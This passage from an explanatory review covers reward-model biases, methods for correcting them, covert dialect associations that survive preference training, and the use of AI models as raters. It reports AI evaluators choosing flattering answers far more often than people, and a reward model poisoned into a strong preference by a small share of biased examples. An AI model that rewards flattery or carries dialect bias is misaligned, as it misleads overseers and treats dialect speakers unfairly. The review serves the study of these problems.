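*One Bias After Another* measured how correcting a reward model affects the final answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each math question, and the reward model picked the best. Removing the reward model's direction for wordiness raised the accuracy of the chosen answers slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. An equivalent test for dialect would be to ask the trained model the same questions in both dialects and compare the accuracy and detail of its replies.

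Corrections also differ in how well they carry over to later models. The weights Wang and colleagues calculated with one Gemma model worked unchanged on a smaller and a larger Gemma model, and partly worked on a Llama model. A direction inside a reward model is specific to that model, so the developer has to find it again after retraining. New labels can also bring a bias back. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward model a strong preference for lists using only a tiny share of biased examples.

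### Biases nobody listed

Most of these methods require someone to name the feature to remove. Automatic audits can suggest candidates, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses such an audit to guide a correction. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six features that might earn undeserved reward, including repetition, prestigious-sounding language and numerical estimates of uncertainty. It then trained three reward models on examples designed to counter these features. All three did better on two tests of bias, and their general ability stayed about the same.

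*UNMASK* (2026) searched a preference benchmark for surface features that predict the labels, and found the known effects of length and formatting without being told to look for them. In one part of the benchmark, none of its 95 candidate features reliably predicted the labels. The researchers point out that the labels there might have no link to surface features, or might depend on one that the software cannot describe. A developer faces the same ambiguity whenever a search for bias finds nothing.

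*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) aims to correct reward models without a list of biases. It proves that, under certain assumptions about how text arises, a model can recover the factors that reflect people's intended preferences even if nobody has measured the irrelevant factors. The method relies heavily on these assumptions because the labels fit equally well whether dialect is a bias or part of quality, so they can't distinguish the two on their own.

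### Associations that survive training

Even a good correction to the reward may not remove every bias the language model has learned. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested for such biases by adapting a 1960s experiment in which listeners heard the same message in two accents and judged the speakers. They gave a language model a sentence such as "He says '...'. He is", with a quotation in either African American English or standard English, and compared how likely the model was to continue with words such as "brilliant". They called these biases covert because the text never mentions race. The biases appeared to be strongest in models trained with human feedback.

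Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured the same associations before and after preference training. They trained Llama 3 8B with three methods, using a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They also tried other preference datasets, three rounds of training instead of one, and a different base model. For another version, they had GPT-3.5 translate 74,806 examples into African American English, in case the model had seen too little of the dialect.

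None of this changed the overall pattern of covert associations much, although associations with explicit words such as "Black" and "White" changed more easily. Llama 3 linked both very favorable and very unfavorable traits with African American English and neutral traits with standard English, so the covert pattern was not simply negative. In one set of tests, though, nearly all the models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. Meta's own version of Llama 3, which had much more training, came closer to treating the dialects alike across traits, but it linked most traits of every kind with standard English.

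A likely reason is that preference labels reward or penalize whole answers, and few answers in these datasets describe the character of someone who speaks a dialect, so few labels bear on what the model associates with such a person. Barnhart and colleagues did not use labels aimed at dialect bias, such as ties or matched examples, which might work better. They also adjusted only a small part of each model, which may have limited the change.

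Like the IAT, these scores measure associations in an artificial task, so a developer can't assume that they predict how a model will treat its users. Hofmann and colleagues did find a connection with decisions, reporting that dialect influenced models' judgments about people's employability and criminality. A developer who corrects a dialect bias in the labels should therefore also test the finished model on such decisions, where the bias may have survived.

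### Replacing people with AI raters

AI raters would avoid some of the problems with human raters, since they don't get tired and can judge thousands of matched pairs in an afternoon. A developer can also show them each pair in both orders and average the results, which cancels a simple bias toward one position.

Language models used as evaluators have biases of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as evaluators. The models chose the flattering version of an answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about 50 percent of the time. The models' choices also differed widely from people's on length and vagueness. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures may not apply to the evaluators developers use now.

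If AI raters choose flattery in 80 percent of pairs of equally good responses, a reward model fitted to their choices would give flattery a score advantage of ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39. That is more than eleven times the advantage of 0.12 that standard English gets when raters choose it 53 percent of the time.

AI raters are not reliable at finding other raters' biased labels either. Min and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer was more helpful, and compared their choices with the labels. At the same false-positive rate, influence functions detected more of the planted biased labels than either model did. They detected about 5 percentage points more than GPT-4o for length bias and about 15 more for flattery bias.

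An AI rater also brings in values from its original training. Christian and colleagues traced the split between "Freedom" and "Love" to the Llama and Gemma models themselves. It appeared in all 21 pairings they compared and generally grew with model size. A developer who used one of these models to label a million comparisons would apply the same leanings to all of them. A panel of different models would help if their biases differed, but models trained on much the same text may well lean the same way.

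AI raters could still do much of the labeling after the developer has audited them, and the methods for correcting human labels also apply to theirs. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* could identify the evaluators' excessive preference for flattery only because people had judged the same pairs. A developer who stopped collecting human judgments could no longer make that comparison.
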